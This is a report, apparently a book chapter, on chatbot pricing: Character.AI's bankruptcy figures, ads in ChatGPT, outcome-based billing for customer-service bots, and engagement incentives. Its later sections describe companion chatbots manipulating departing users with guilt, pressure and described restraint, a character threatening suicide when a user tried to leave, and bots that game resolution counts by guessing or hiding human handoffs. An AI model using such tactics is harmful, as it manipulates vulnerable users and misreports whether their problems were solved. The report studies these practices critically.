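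Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. The next day its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court a sworn account of its finances. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports his account in the most detail.

Adams wrote that the app had about 12 million monthly users and that active users averaged about 120 minutes a day on it. Both figures are uncertain. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026), in a complaint filed that January, put monthly users at more than 20 million. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2023) gave the same two-hour figure when it announced its investment in the company. Between that announcement and Adams's statement, a previous chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the figure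 was 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. Instagram's figure was 70 minutes and TikTok's was 95. "Active users" may also mean people who opened the app that day, a much smaller group than 12 million.

Adams did not say how many subscribers there were. The last published count, from December 2024, was about 139,000. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million in August 2026. If each subscriber paid the full $9.99, that would be about 280,000 people, or 2.3 percent of monthly users. This is in line with the rest of the market, where fewer than 5 percent of companion app users pay, according to research by the ad-quality firm Deepsee.io cited in Rijo's *Explaining companion chatbot* (2026).

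The computing costs come from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site 404 Media. The 2025 revenue figure in the table comes from PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, which reported annualised revenue of about $30 million that summer.

| Period | Computing per month | Revenue per month |
|---|---|---|
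| 2024 | $13.8 million | $0.6 million in January, from subscriptions |
| 2025 | $10 million | about $2.5 million in mid-year |
| January to August 2026 | $7 million ($56.1 million in all) | $5.3 million in August |

Computing for Character.AI's 12 million users cost about 58 cents per user per month in 2026, while revenue in August was 44 cents per user. For subscriptions alone to cover the computing, nearly 6 percent of users would have had to pay $9.99 a month, before app store commissions. Advertising brought in 21 cents per user, which lowered the necessary share to just under 4 percent, but the actual share was still well below that.

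To cut costs, the company moved its models to cheaper processors, laid people off, and switched from building its own models from scratch to adapting ones that anyone can download. It introduced ads in mid-2025 and began selling extras inside the app in early 2026, which brought its pricing closer to what DellaVigna and Malmendier's theory predicts.

The computing bill halved between 2024 and 2026, partly because the company had fewer users. The PYMNTS report gives 20 million monthly users for February 2025, so computing cost about 50 cents per user that year, slightly less than in 2026. If average use rose from 80 to 120 minutes a day, each minute became cheaper, but longer conversations offset the saving. However, these user counts come from different sources, and the company may have measured them differently.

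### What else went wrong

Character.AI cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that several families had sued, saying their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app. Kentucky's complaint alleged that the app encouraged suicide and exposed minors to sexual content. In May 2026, Pennsylvania also sued over a chatbot that posed as a licensed psychiatrist.

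Regulation and lawsuits also affected revenue. The company began restricting open-ended chats for users under 18 in October 2025 and eventually ended them. Many of its users had been young, so this probably lost the company subscribers and ad views, though it also reduced its computing use. Rijo adds that lawsuits and regulators deterred investors, whose money the company needed because of its losses.

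Still, Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered the business unsustainable even without its legal problems. In August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month on revenue of $5.3 million, so it was spending around $14 million. About half of that went to computing and roughly $2.5 million to salaries. Even if computing had been free, the company would have lost at least $1 million a month. Some of the remaining $4 million or so must have gone to lawyers, but some went to the marketing that Adams credited with raising subscriptions.

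Character.AI went bankrupt despite strong demand for companion apps, which earned $150 million from mobile users in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). The most likely explanation is that the company gave most of its users far more conversation than their subscriptions and ads could pay for, and that the lawsuits made investors stop covering the difference sooner than they otherwise would have.

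On December 2 the company announced that a firm named Smirks and Pangs had won an auction for the app with a bid of just over $32 million in cash and other consideration. That is less than the company has recently been losing every four months. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the court will consider both sales on December 7 and 8, and the buyer intends to keep the app running. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18.

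### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October it was selling them in 83 countries to more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early December that ads were earning $3 billion a year at their current rate, up from $2 billion before the holiday season and $1 billion in August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that Friar's figure followed Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year, so the rate may not last.

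MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies were complaining online, days before OpenAI announced its first billion dollars, that the ads weren't performing. If that continues, ad prices will fall, and an extra minute of use will be worth less.

Smaller companies can now put ads in their chatbots without their own sales team. Rijo describes a small industry that places ads inside other companies' chatbots. Kontext, one of the first such firms, raised $10 million in 2025, and the advertising company Taboola opened its own system to outside chatbot developers in June 2026. But the research firm EMARKETER expects more than 80 percent of American spending on AI advertising in 2026 to go to ads beside AI-written content, such as summaries of search results, rather than to ads in chats.

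A company can also profit from a conversation without putting an ad in it. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use what people tell its AI assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. An extra minute of conversation is then worth little to Meta unless the user reveals an interest it didn't already know about.

### When ads pay for the conversation

An ad-supported minute makes money if its ads earn more than the computing costs. The next table shows how many ad views per hour are needed to cover the computing at $25 per thousand views (the price from the first example) and at $5 per thousand.

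| Conversation | Computing per hour | Views needed at $25 | Views needed at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, ten cents a minute | $6.00 | 240 | 1,200 |
| Typed, 0.2 cents a minute | $0.12 | 5 | 24 |
| Character.AI, estimated | $0.01 to $0.04 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 2 to 8 |

Users would not tolerate four ads a minute, so revenue from ad views cannot cover voice at this cost. Five ads an hour in a typed chat is quite plausible. The lower estimate for Character.AI is based on all 12 million users chatting for two hours every day, and the higher one is based on a quarter of them doing so.

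By that reckoning, one or two well-paid ads an hour would have covered Character.AI's computing. But its August ad revenue of $2.5 million was only about 36 percent of its average monthly computing bill, a ratio that doesn't depend on how long users chatted. The company must have shown very few ads or sold them very cheaply. Advertisers probably pay much less to appear beside a role-play than beside a question about washing machines. On average, then, an hour of free conversation on Character.AI lost money even with ads. An additional hour may have cost less than the average, though, if the company was already paying for idle computers.

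ChatGPT has a better position, since many of its users are about to spend money. In OpenAI's examples, they are choosing software, planning a renovation or looking for a job. $3 billion a year spread over a billion weekly users is $3 each. At 0.2 cents a minute, that pays for 25 hours of typed conversation a year, or about four minutes a day. It would pay for only half an hour of voice conversation a year.

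These averages don't show how ad revenue varies by subject. Ten more minutes about a leaking boiler may well bring a paid ad, while ten more about a divorce may bring none. Advertising therefore rewards conversation about things for sale more than conversation in general. A seller could exploit this by having its chatbot end an answer about back pain with a question about the user's mattress.

The incentive also depends on whether advertisers pay for views or clicks. Payment per view favours longer conversations because they leave room for more views. A click takes the user away to the advertiser's website, so a seller paid per click wants the conversation to last until the user is ready to buy and then end. At $5 a click, one click pays for more than 40 hours of typed conversation at 0.2 cents a minute. Padding the conversation to gain another view or two would lose the seller money if it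 put off a user who was about to click.

### Promises about ads

When OpenAI announced its ads in January 2026, it promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. It said it would label ads, keep them separate from the answers, and always offer an ad-free paid plan. It also said it would not share users' conversations with advertisers or sell them users' data. It ruled out ads for users it believed to be under 18 and ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

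These promises deal mainly with bias and privacy. A company could keep all of them and its chatbot could still ask about the mattress, since the question is part of the conversation and no advertiser has paid for it. OpenAI's separate promise not to optimise for time spent addresses the incentive to prolong conversations more directly, but outsiders can't easily check it. They could check part of the promise about answers by sending the same questions to ChatGPT's ad-supported and ad-free plans and comparing the replies and follow-up questions. Any difference might not come from the ads, because the plans may also use different models.

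Anthropic refuses ads in Claude and objects to the incentive they create. In its example, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore the possible causes, while one with ads would have a reason to consider whether there was something to sell. Anthropic adds that ads would feel out of place because people often tell Claude personal things, and that companies with advertising revenue tend to want more of it.

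Perplexity, an AI search company, had tried ads and was phasing them out by February 2026. Its executives told the Financial Times that ads could make users doubt the answers. Unlike Anthropic's reason, this one applies even if the ads don't affect the answers.

These refusals are sincere as far as anyone can tell, but they are also good marketing, and Anthropic made its pledge the subject of a Super Bowl commercial. The pledge also costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has far fewer free users to support. The pledge is not permanent, and Anthropic said it would explain why if it ever had to reconsider.

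### Do subscriptions align the seller with the user?

People who dislike advertising often argue, with good reason, that subscriptions put the seller on the user's side. The money comes from the user, not from someone who wants to influence them. The seller has to earn it again every month, and each unnecessary minute costs the seller money. If a subscriber wants a letter drafted, both sides gain when the chatbot gets it right the first time.

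The argument is strongest for voice and other expensive uses, where padding immediately raises the seller's costs. It is weaker for typed chat, where costs do little to restrain a seller who thinks attachment keeps people paying. Renewal is also a poor measure of benefit, because people pay the same fee whether they renew because the tool is useful, out of habit, or because they forgot to cancel, as the gym members did.

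Most users of subscription chatbots don't subscribe. *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that 3 percent of American households pay for AI for personal use. Someone on a free plan brings in nothing until they upgrade or see an ad, so the seller has an incentive to make them want more than the free plan allows. The seller can do this by offering a good product with a fair limit, or by having a character become affectionate just before the user reaches the limit.

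A business with a smaller free audience has less of this problem. According to Sacra's figures, the subscription-based companion chatbot Replika earned $12 to $15 a year per monthly user, while Character.AI earned about $5 at its August 2026 rate, nearly half of it from ads.

A company that loses money has to please its investors as well as its subscribers. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company spent that amount in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), in which OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, cited growth in weekly users of its coding tool and its 9 million paying business users as signs of the company's scale. When a16z invested in Character.AI, it marvelled at the "whopping two hours per day" that people spent there.

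A target for weekly users gives a company a reason to bring people back but not to keep them talking, because someone who asks one question in a week counts the same as someone who talks all week. If the target is minutes per day, the company has a reason to prolong conversations, even when every extra minute loses money.

For a while, this reward can be much larger than any subscription fee. In 2025 Character.AI was exploring a sale or new funding at a valuation of about $1 billion, or $50 for each of its 20 million monthly users. Each user was bringing in $1.50 a year. A manager who believed the $50 figure would have been right to spend several dollars on computing to keep one more user. The winning bid for the app in December 2026 was less than $3 per user.

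## Charging by the outcome

None of the tariffs described so far depends on whether the conversation helped anyone. Outcome-based pricing is meant to, because the seller charges only when a defined result occurs. Most of these contracts are for customer service, where the result is usually a "resolution", meaning the chatbot handled a customer's problem without a human's help. But sellers rarely know whether the problem was solved, so the charge depends heavily on how the contract defines a resolution.

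### Conversations, actions and resolutions

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, also sells chatbots called Agentforce. *Agentforce Pricing* lists prices of $2 per conversation, $2 per resolution, and half a cent per "Flex Credit". A standard action, such as looking up an order, uses 20 credits, or ten cents. In one of Salesforce's examples, a customer asks where an order is, and the chatbot identifies the customer and retrieves the order. Those two actions cost the business 20 cents.

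If the chatbot fails and a human has to take over, the business pays $2 under the conversation price, 20 cents under the action price and nothing under the resolution price. For a task this simple, paying by resolution is cheaper than paying by action only if the chatbot succeeds less than 10 percent of the time. At a 70 percent success rate, the two cost the same for a task that takes 14 actions. The seller also earns more from unnecessary actions under the action price, much as it would from unnecessary text under a token price.

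Gupta found outcome pricing only in customer service, and argues that results there are "contractible", meaning both sides can observe and audit them well enough to base a bill on them. Outcome pricing may be spreading. Constellation Research reports in *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* that Oracle has such prices in healthcare and hospitality, and expects haggling over definitions.

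### What counts as a resolution

Intercom has renamed itself Fin, after its chatbot, and Salesforce agreed in June 2026 to buy it for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). Fin charges $0.99 per resolution, which means that the customer confirms the answer helped or leaves after an answer without asking for more help. If the customer is silent for 24 hours, Fin assumes success. It cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. The $49 base plan includes 50 resolutions a month and unused ones expire, so a business that needs only five pays $9.80 for each.

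Salesforce's own product, Help Agent, charges $2 per outcome. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives the formal definition of an outcome. The conversation must have at least two turns, and the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative. The conversation must also either end without the customer going to a human or receive explicitly positive final feedback. If the customer gives no explicit feedback, Salesforce bills when the session times out, after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on the phone.

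Zendesk, another customer-service company, changed its billing rules in May 2026. Once a conversation has gone 72 hours without a follow-up, Zendesk now uses a language model to judge whether the chatbot solved the problem. If so, Zendesk counts the resolution as "verified" and bills for it; otherwise the conversation is "contained" and free. Zendesk doesn't publish the price, but *Zendesk AI Pricing in 2026* (2026) puts it at about $1.50 per verified resolution for customers who commit in advance and $2 for others.

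Sierra, a startup that builds voice and chat agents for large companies, negotiates with each client what counts as an outcome. According to Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, it may be a solved problem, a sale or a customer persuaded not to cancel, and Sierra usually doesn't charge if a human has to take over. AgentScout's *Sierra's $15.8B Journey* (2026), a weak source, gives a price of $1 to $2.50 per resolution.

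| Product | Fee | What happens when the customer goes silent | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Fin bills after 24 hours if its last message was an answer | Fin, by fixed rules |
| Help Agent | $2 | Salesforce bills at the end of the session | Salesforce, by fixed rules |
| Zendesk | about $1.50 to $2 | Zendesk bills after 72 hours if its model approves | Zendesk's language model |
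| Sierra | about $1 to $2.50 | Depends on the contract | Criteria that both sides agree in advance |

Smaller products vary even more in what they count as a resolution. Re:amaze's *How AI Agent Resolutions Are Counted and Billed* counts any conversation that never reaches a human, and lists a fee of $0.85 for each. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer and a language model's approval. A low fee can therefore still mean a high cost per solution. If only 40 percent of the conversations billed at $0.85 ended in a solution, each solution would cost $2.13.

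Sellers' advertising tends to be more generous than their terms. When Salesforce launched Help Agent, it promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". Under the formal definition, however, if a customer closes the window in disgust and goes to a competitor, the conversation counts as a resolution provided there were two turns. Martin asked about this case, and a Salesforce executive replied that the company cannot see why a customer closes a tab. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes a charge that applies only when the customer confirms the answer worked, but Fin's terms also allow a charge when the customer doesn't reply.

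### What the fee rewards

Let p be the fee, q the chance that a conversation counts as resolved, c the cost of a minute and T the number of minutes. The seller can expect to make

pq − cT

from the conversation. Suppose the fee is $1 and voice costs ten cents a minute. An easy problem that takes three minutes and has a 90 percent chance of success earns the seller 60 cents. A hard one that takes 15 minutes and has a 40 percent chance loses $1.10. So the seller does best to keep conversations short and avoid hard problems. In typed chat, at 0.2 cents a minute, the same hard problem earns 37 cents, and the seller has little reason to turn it away.

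In the formula, q is the chance that a conversation counts as resolved, whether or not the chatbot solved the problem. A seller can raise q by building a better chatbot or by getting failed conversations counted as resolved.

A chatbot seller that charges by the outcome can still profit from longer conversations, particularly if the user doesn't want the outcome. Suppose a company pays the seller $10 for every customer who calls to cancel but ends up staying, and voice costs the seller ten cents a minute. Ten more minutes of persuasion are profitable if they raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The company and the seller both gain, while the caller who wanted to cancel loses ten minutes. Sellers may have a second reason to prolong phone calls, since Intercom, for example, charges for calls by the minute in addition to the outcome fee.

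The seller's software may also decide which fee applies. For sales conversations, Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin decides that a potential buyer meets the business's criteria, and $0.99 when it decides they don't. Intercom therefore earns $9 more if Fin accepts a borderline buyer. The business will eventually notice if Fin sends it hopeless prospects, but not if Fin is slightly too lenient.

### Silence

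Silence is the weakest evidence of success, but it probably affects the bill most, since many people don't thank a chatbot. If a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, Fin charges $0.99, unless it detected the frustration and passed the customer to a human. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* criticises a similar measure, the containment rate (the share of conversations that end without a human), because it cannot separate satisfied customers from those who gave up. On the forum page *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, a Zendesk customer had already asked in May 2024 why abandoned conversations that clearly had no solution counted as resolutions.

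Fin earns its fee if the customer disappears after an answer, but not after a clarifying question. When the chatbot isn't sure which of two products the customer means, guessing therefore pays better than asking, at least with customers who are about to leave anyway.

Zendesk's language model should catch the most obvious failures, and Zendesk (2026) describes it as a dedicated evaluation model that confirms each result independently of the chatbot. But Zendesk runs both and earns money only when the evaluation model confirms a result. That model also checks only the conversation. If the chatbot promises a refund within five days, the 72 hours end before the customer can know whether the money has arrived.

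The new rules are still an improvement. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes the old ones, which counted some automatic email replies as resolutions if neither the customer nor the staff wrote anything in the next 72 hours. A business that took four days to answer its email could have paid for a resolution while the customer was still waiting. Zendesk stopped charging for these replies in May 2026.

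### Reaching a human

The seller usually loses its fee when a conversation is transferred to a human. Kaizo's *Containment Rate* argues that once a company sets a target for containment, the cheapest way to meet it is to make the human harder to reach. Kaizo sells customer-service software and gives no data, but its argument is plausible because hiding a button costs almost nothing, while teaching a chatbot to handle a disputed insurance claim may take months.

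The business that pays for the chatbot may not object, because a ten-minute transfer costs it $3.33 in wages, as in the earlier example, while a customer who gives up costs it $0.99. Its self-interest protects callers from padding when it pays by the minute, but doesn't protect them here, especially if they can't easily switch to a competitor.

A business pays $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure the business wrote that ends by handing the customer to a human. The same transfer is free if Fin makes it under the business's general rules. The charge gives Fin's vendor a reason to make the handover prompt, but the business then pays for both the outcome and an employee to finish the job.

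### Easy cases and split problems

A seller can also raise its success rate by taking only easy problems. This is often what everyone wants, since a chatbot shouldn't spend half an hour failing at something a human could fix. It causes trouble when customers with hard problems have to sit through a failed attempt first, or when a business uses the success rate on lost passwords to predict the rate on billing disputes.

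A uniform fee also overcharges for easy problems, as the 20-cent order enquiry shows. A contract can set higher fees for harder ones, and AgentScout reports that Sierra's fee varies with complexity. The two sides then have to agree which problems are hard. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) warns that outcome pricing is more complicated than the alternatives and says the company runs into a new issue every quarter.

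Sellers count conversations, so they earn more when one problem takes several. With Fin, two questions cost $0.99 if the customer asks them in the same conversation and $1.98 if not. A chatbot that explains why a parcel is late, but not how to claim a refund, may earn a second fee when the customer comes back to ask. Fin's cancellation rule prevents this only if the customer returns to the same conversation. Zendesk's old rules counted one person's visits separately if they came through different channels, browsers or devices. Salesforce judges each session only by what happens within it, so a customer who gets a wrong answer on Monday and calls again on Tuesday could generate two $2 charges for one problem.

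### Why better measurement doesn't fully solve this

In a 1991 paper on workers with several tasks, the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom showed why paying for results can backfire. A teacher, for example, can spend the day preparing pupils for a test or teaching them to think for themselves. The school wants both but can measure only test scores. On a fixed salary, a teacher who likes the work has no financial reason to favour either activity and may as well divide the day as the school asks. If the school adds a bonus for test scores, every hour spent teaching independent thinking costs the teacher part of the bonus, so a larger bonus shifts more time to test preparation.

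Even when test scores are measured perfectly, the best bonus for raising them may be zero if the unmeasured work matters enough. Measuring the other task too, or giving it to someone else, would help.

A chatbot seller's effort consists mainly of its engineers' time and its spending on computing. The seller can divide these between making more conversations count as resolved and making the chatbot more accurate, more likely to mention a related problem, or more patient with upset customers. The result applies only where these goals compete. A more capable model may well improve everything at once, and then a strong reward for resolutions does no harm. The danger is greatest when the seller can easily raise the count without improving the model.

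Businesses can also try to measure quality and pay for it, as in the contracts for text discussed under token pricing. But *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), which favours such contracts, concedes that evaluating an AI's work is noisy and costly, and that the evaluator is often another AI. It also considers a future in which a few large developers dominate the market and only buyers with enough market power can negotiate payment by outcome.

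### A hundred contacts

In this example, 100 customers contact a business, each with one problem. The chatbot's seller charges $1 per resolution, and every transfer to a human costs the business $3.33 in wages. Under the strict definition, a resolution is a problem the chatbot solved. Under the loose definition, it is any conversation that doesn't reach a human.

| | Strict definition | Loose definition, same chatbot | Loose definition, seller adapts |
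|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solves the problem | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Customer gives up | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| Human solves the problem | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Problems solved in all | 90 | 90 | 65 |
| Resolutions on the bill | 60 | 70 | 85 |
| Chatbot bill | $60 | $70 | $85 |
| Wages | $100 | $100 | $50 |
| Total cost | $160 | $170 | $135 |

Loosening the definition adds $10 to the bill even if the seller changes nothing. But the seller now earns as much from a wrong answer as from a right one, so it switches to a cheaper model that solves 50 problems instead of 60. It earns nothing from transfers, so it also makes it harder for customers to reach a human. The bill rises by another $15, and 25 fewer customers get their problem solved.

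The business may still be pleased. Its resolution rate has risen from 60 to 85 percent, and halving its wage bill has cut its total cost by $25. The business loses from the change only if each of the 25 additional failures costs it more than a dollar in repeat calls and lost sales. That is quite likely for a shop with competitors, but much less likely for a landlord or a tax office.

### Evidence from customer service

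The best evidence on resolutions and satisfaction comes from Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment that the company ran in August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. One of the researchers works for Alibaba, but the others are at universities. Some workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard problems, and they took over when necessary. The others handled everything themselves.

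The AI shortened the average chat and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem, but it substantially lowered customers' ratings of the chats it was eligible to handle. It would have scored about as well as the humans under a contract that paid for the absence of repeat contacts, but clearly worse under one that paid for ratings. Ratings also have a weakness, because customers rated only 17 percent of chats.

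Across the experiment, 43 percent of chats led to another contact about the same problem within seven days. The AI was eligible for fewer than 10 percent of these chats, so most did not involve it. Still, if so many customers come back within a week, one or three days without another contact is poor evidence that a problem is solved.

Transfers to human workers worked well when the AI couldn't solve a technical problem. They worked less well when an algorithm transferred customers who were already frustrated, partly because the workers then sent fewer messages and offered less help. Delaying a transfer to try to earn a fee may therefore make the problem harder for the human who eventually takes over.

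Alibaba's workers were also on a kind of outcome pay, earning a sum per resolved chat multiplied by a bonus for quality. For chats the AI could handle, Wang and colleagues mention only payment by volume. Workers who supervised the AI gave more attention to their other chats, where the quality bonus applied. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this, though Wang and colleagues attribute it to the AI freeing up the workers' time. Pay cannot explain why workers tried harder after technical failures than with frustrated customers, because the rate was the same. The experiment is more than two years old, and current models would probably do better.

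Expert reviewers can find mistakes that customers miss. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a support agent that its builders tested in live chats. Specialists reviewed 747 conversations and found at least one error in 25.9 percent of those in the control group, compared with 9.3 percent of those with the new agent. The largest improvement was that the new agent took fewer actions unrelated to what the customer needed. A seller paid whenever customers don't complain would have had little reason to make that improvement unless the mistakes led to complaints.

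Sellers' own success rates are much harder to interpret. Salesforce reports that Agentforce resolved 70 percent of 4.3 million enquiries on Salesforce's help site, but Salesforce chose the site and counted the resolutions itself. Zendesk changed how it calculates its published rate in May 2026. The rate now includes contained conversations as well as verified ones, according to *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), although Zendesk bills only for the verified ones. A business with 60 verified and 10 contained conversations out of 100 would have seen its rate rise from 60 to 70 percent without the chatbot resolving any more enquiries.

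### Tutoring, therapy and companionship

Outcome pricing would mean paying a tutor for what a student learns, or a therapist for recovery, instead of for hours of talk. That is attractive, but Sierra thinks it works only when the software does most of the work by itself and both sides can clearly attribute the result to it. Personal conversation rarely meets either condition.

Tutoring comes closest to suiting this kind of pricing, because exams provide a result that neither the tutor nor the student controls. But the student does most of the work. Suppose a tutoring chatbot charges $100 if the student passes. A student whose chance of passing rises from 50 to 60 percent with the chatbot brings in $60 on average, of which $50 would have come without teaching. A student whose chance rises from 90 to 92 percent brings in $92. The seller would prefer the strong student, whom the chatbot hardly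 helps. Paying for improvement over a predicted grade would be fairer, but somebody has to make the prediction, and the seller would still have reason to neglect whatever isn't on the exam.

In therapy, results come slowly and are largely private. A seller could charge when a patient's score on a depression questionnaire improves, but the patient fills in the questionnaire and might misreport symptoms to please the chatbot or avoid the fee. The customer-service contracts avoid the problem with the fee because the person who judges the answer doesn't pay for it. Treating silence as success would also be far more dangerous in therapy than in customer service, since a patient who stops writing may have recovered or may be in serious trouble. The patients most in need of help would also be the least profitable to accept.

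Disputes would also be harder to settle. When a business questions a charge, Salesforce can show it the full transcript. Few patients would want an auditor to read their therapy sessions, and an individual has neither a business's bargaining power nor its thousands of similar cases to check a bill against.

It's hard to say what the outcome of a companion chatbot would be. A company could charge when a user reports feeling less lonely, but that would reward it for flattery. It could instead charge when the user makes a friend, but it might then lose the customer. Some users do want help meeting people, and such a fee is conceivable for them. But someone who wants company in the evening is buying the conversation itself, so there is no separate result to charge for.

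## How the incentive reaches the chatbot's behaviour

A language model earns nothing from a long conversation and may have no information about how the company charges, so per-minute pricing changes what the chatbot says only if the company passes the incentive on. This can happen when managers choose a target, when staff test new versions on users, when the developer trains the model, when the deployer writes its instructions, and when designers add features such as memory and notifications. Some of these steps can lengthen conversations without anyone intending it.

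### From a target to a reply

Suppose the managers of a companion app want more subscribers to renew. Renewals take a month to measure, so the managers ask the product team to raise minutes per day instead. The team randomly assigns users to two versions of the chatbot, one that just answers and one that ends every answer with a question. If the second gets 5 percent more minutes, the team keeps it. After a year of such tests, the chatbot may have a dozen habits that lengthen conversations, even though the managers cared about minutes only as a sign that people liked the app.

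Tests of this kind, known as A/B tests, don't show why people stayed. *TourMart* (2026), a paper on AI travel agents, points out that a booking looks the same in an A/B test whether the software found the traveller a better trip or steered them to one that pays a higher commission. Minutes are ambiguous in the same way. A user may stay because the answer was useful or because it was incomplete.

Training can lengthen replies with even less intent on the developer's part. Developers often train models on judgements by people or other models about which of two replies is better. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites evidence that a common method for this training can make replies longer, even though users often prefer short answers to simple questions. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that, for personal advice, training mostly rewards what the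 user approves of at the end of a turn, regardless of what they think of it a month later.

Instructions are different because somebody has to write them, but on apps that let people create characters, the writer may be another user. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had had romantic relationships with chatbots. One had chosen a user-made character on Character.AI, based on a mentally ill character from a book she didn't know. He became possessive and threatened suicide when she tried to break up with him. The company may not have planned any of this, but it stood to gain if she stayed.

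### Training for longer conversations

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which a company trained the chatbot on the companion app Chai to keep people talking. Using 50 million partial conversations, the company labelled each of the chatbot's replies by what the user did next and trained a small model to predict those labels. The chatbot then drafted four replies to every message and sent the one with the best predicted score.

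The researchers tried three kinds of label on separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of the same chatbot without scoring. The last column gives the product of the two effects, a rough guide to total conversation.

| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Users retained at day 30 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user will reply | +23.6% | +12.1% | +39% |
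| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% | +29% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% | +52% |

A seller that charges by the minute cares about the last column, while a subscription seller cares mainly about retention. If they had to choose between the first two labels, the per-minute seller would train the chatbot to get replies and the subscription seller would train it to avoid unsatisfactory ones. Pricing could therefore affect training even if both companies had the same users and the same model. However, both would do best with the combined label. The comparison is rough because the retention figures' margins of error are about 4.5 points and users who stay may talk less often than those who leave.

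Irvine and colleagues treat longer conversations as a sign that users are enjoying themselves, but they didn't measure whether users were better off. Their system chose whichever draft seemed most likely to get a reply, so nobody had to write a manipulative line. A draft that ended with a question or a partly told secret would presumably have been chosen often. With more data, the same approach lengthened conversations by more than 50 percent.

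Users who have longer conversations aren't always more loyal. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that people who had very long sessions with Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, had fewer sessions than average. This is only a correlation, and some of these users may have satisfied their curiosity in one evening.

### What companion apps say when users leave

A goodbye is a good moment to look for this incentive's effect, because the user has plainly said that the conversation should end. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how the six most-downloaded companion apps responded to goodbyes. An AI model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

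Five of the apps used at least one of six manipulative tactics in 37.4 percent of their replies: PolyBuzz in 59 percent, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.AI in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5. The sixth app, Flourish, never used any. The paper's abstract gives the overall rate as 43 percent, which doesn't match its figures for the individual apps.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on people. The table combines results from the audit and two of their experiments. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a reply could use several tactics.

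| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Time spent after the goodbye | Intention to quit, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral reply) | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
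| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on talking | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study. The website then told them to say goodbye, and the companion either replied neutrally or used one of the five tactics. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply. The widely quoted increase in engagement of "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages. People sent an average of 0.23 messages after the neutral reply and 3.6 after the companion hinted at one more thing. Time rose about sixfold, by 82 seconds.

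At $1.99 a minute, those 82 seconds would earn a seller $2.72. But the apps in the audit earned money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. For a subscription app, 82 seconds of typed chat costs about a quarter of a cent and brings in nothing unless it makes the user more likely to return. The study is therefore evidence of what companies do when they want to retain users, and a per-minute seller would have a stronger and more immediate reason to use the same tactics.

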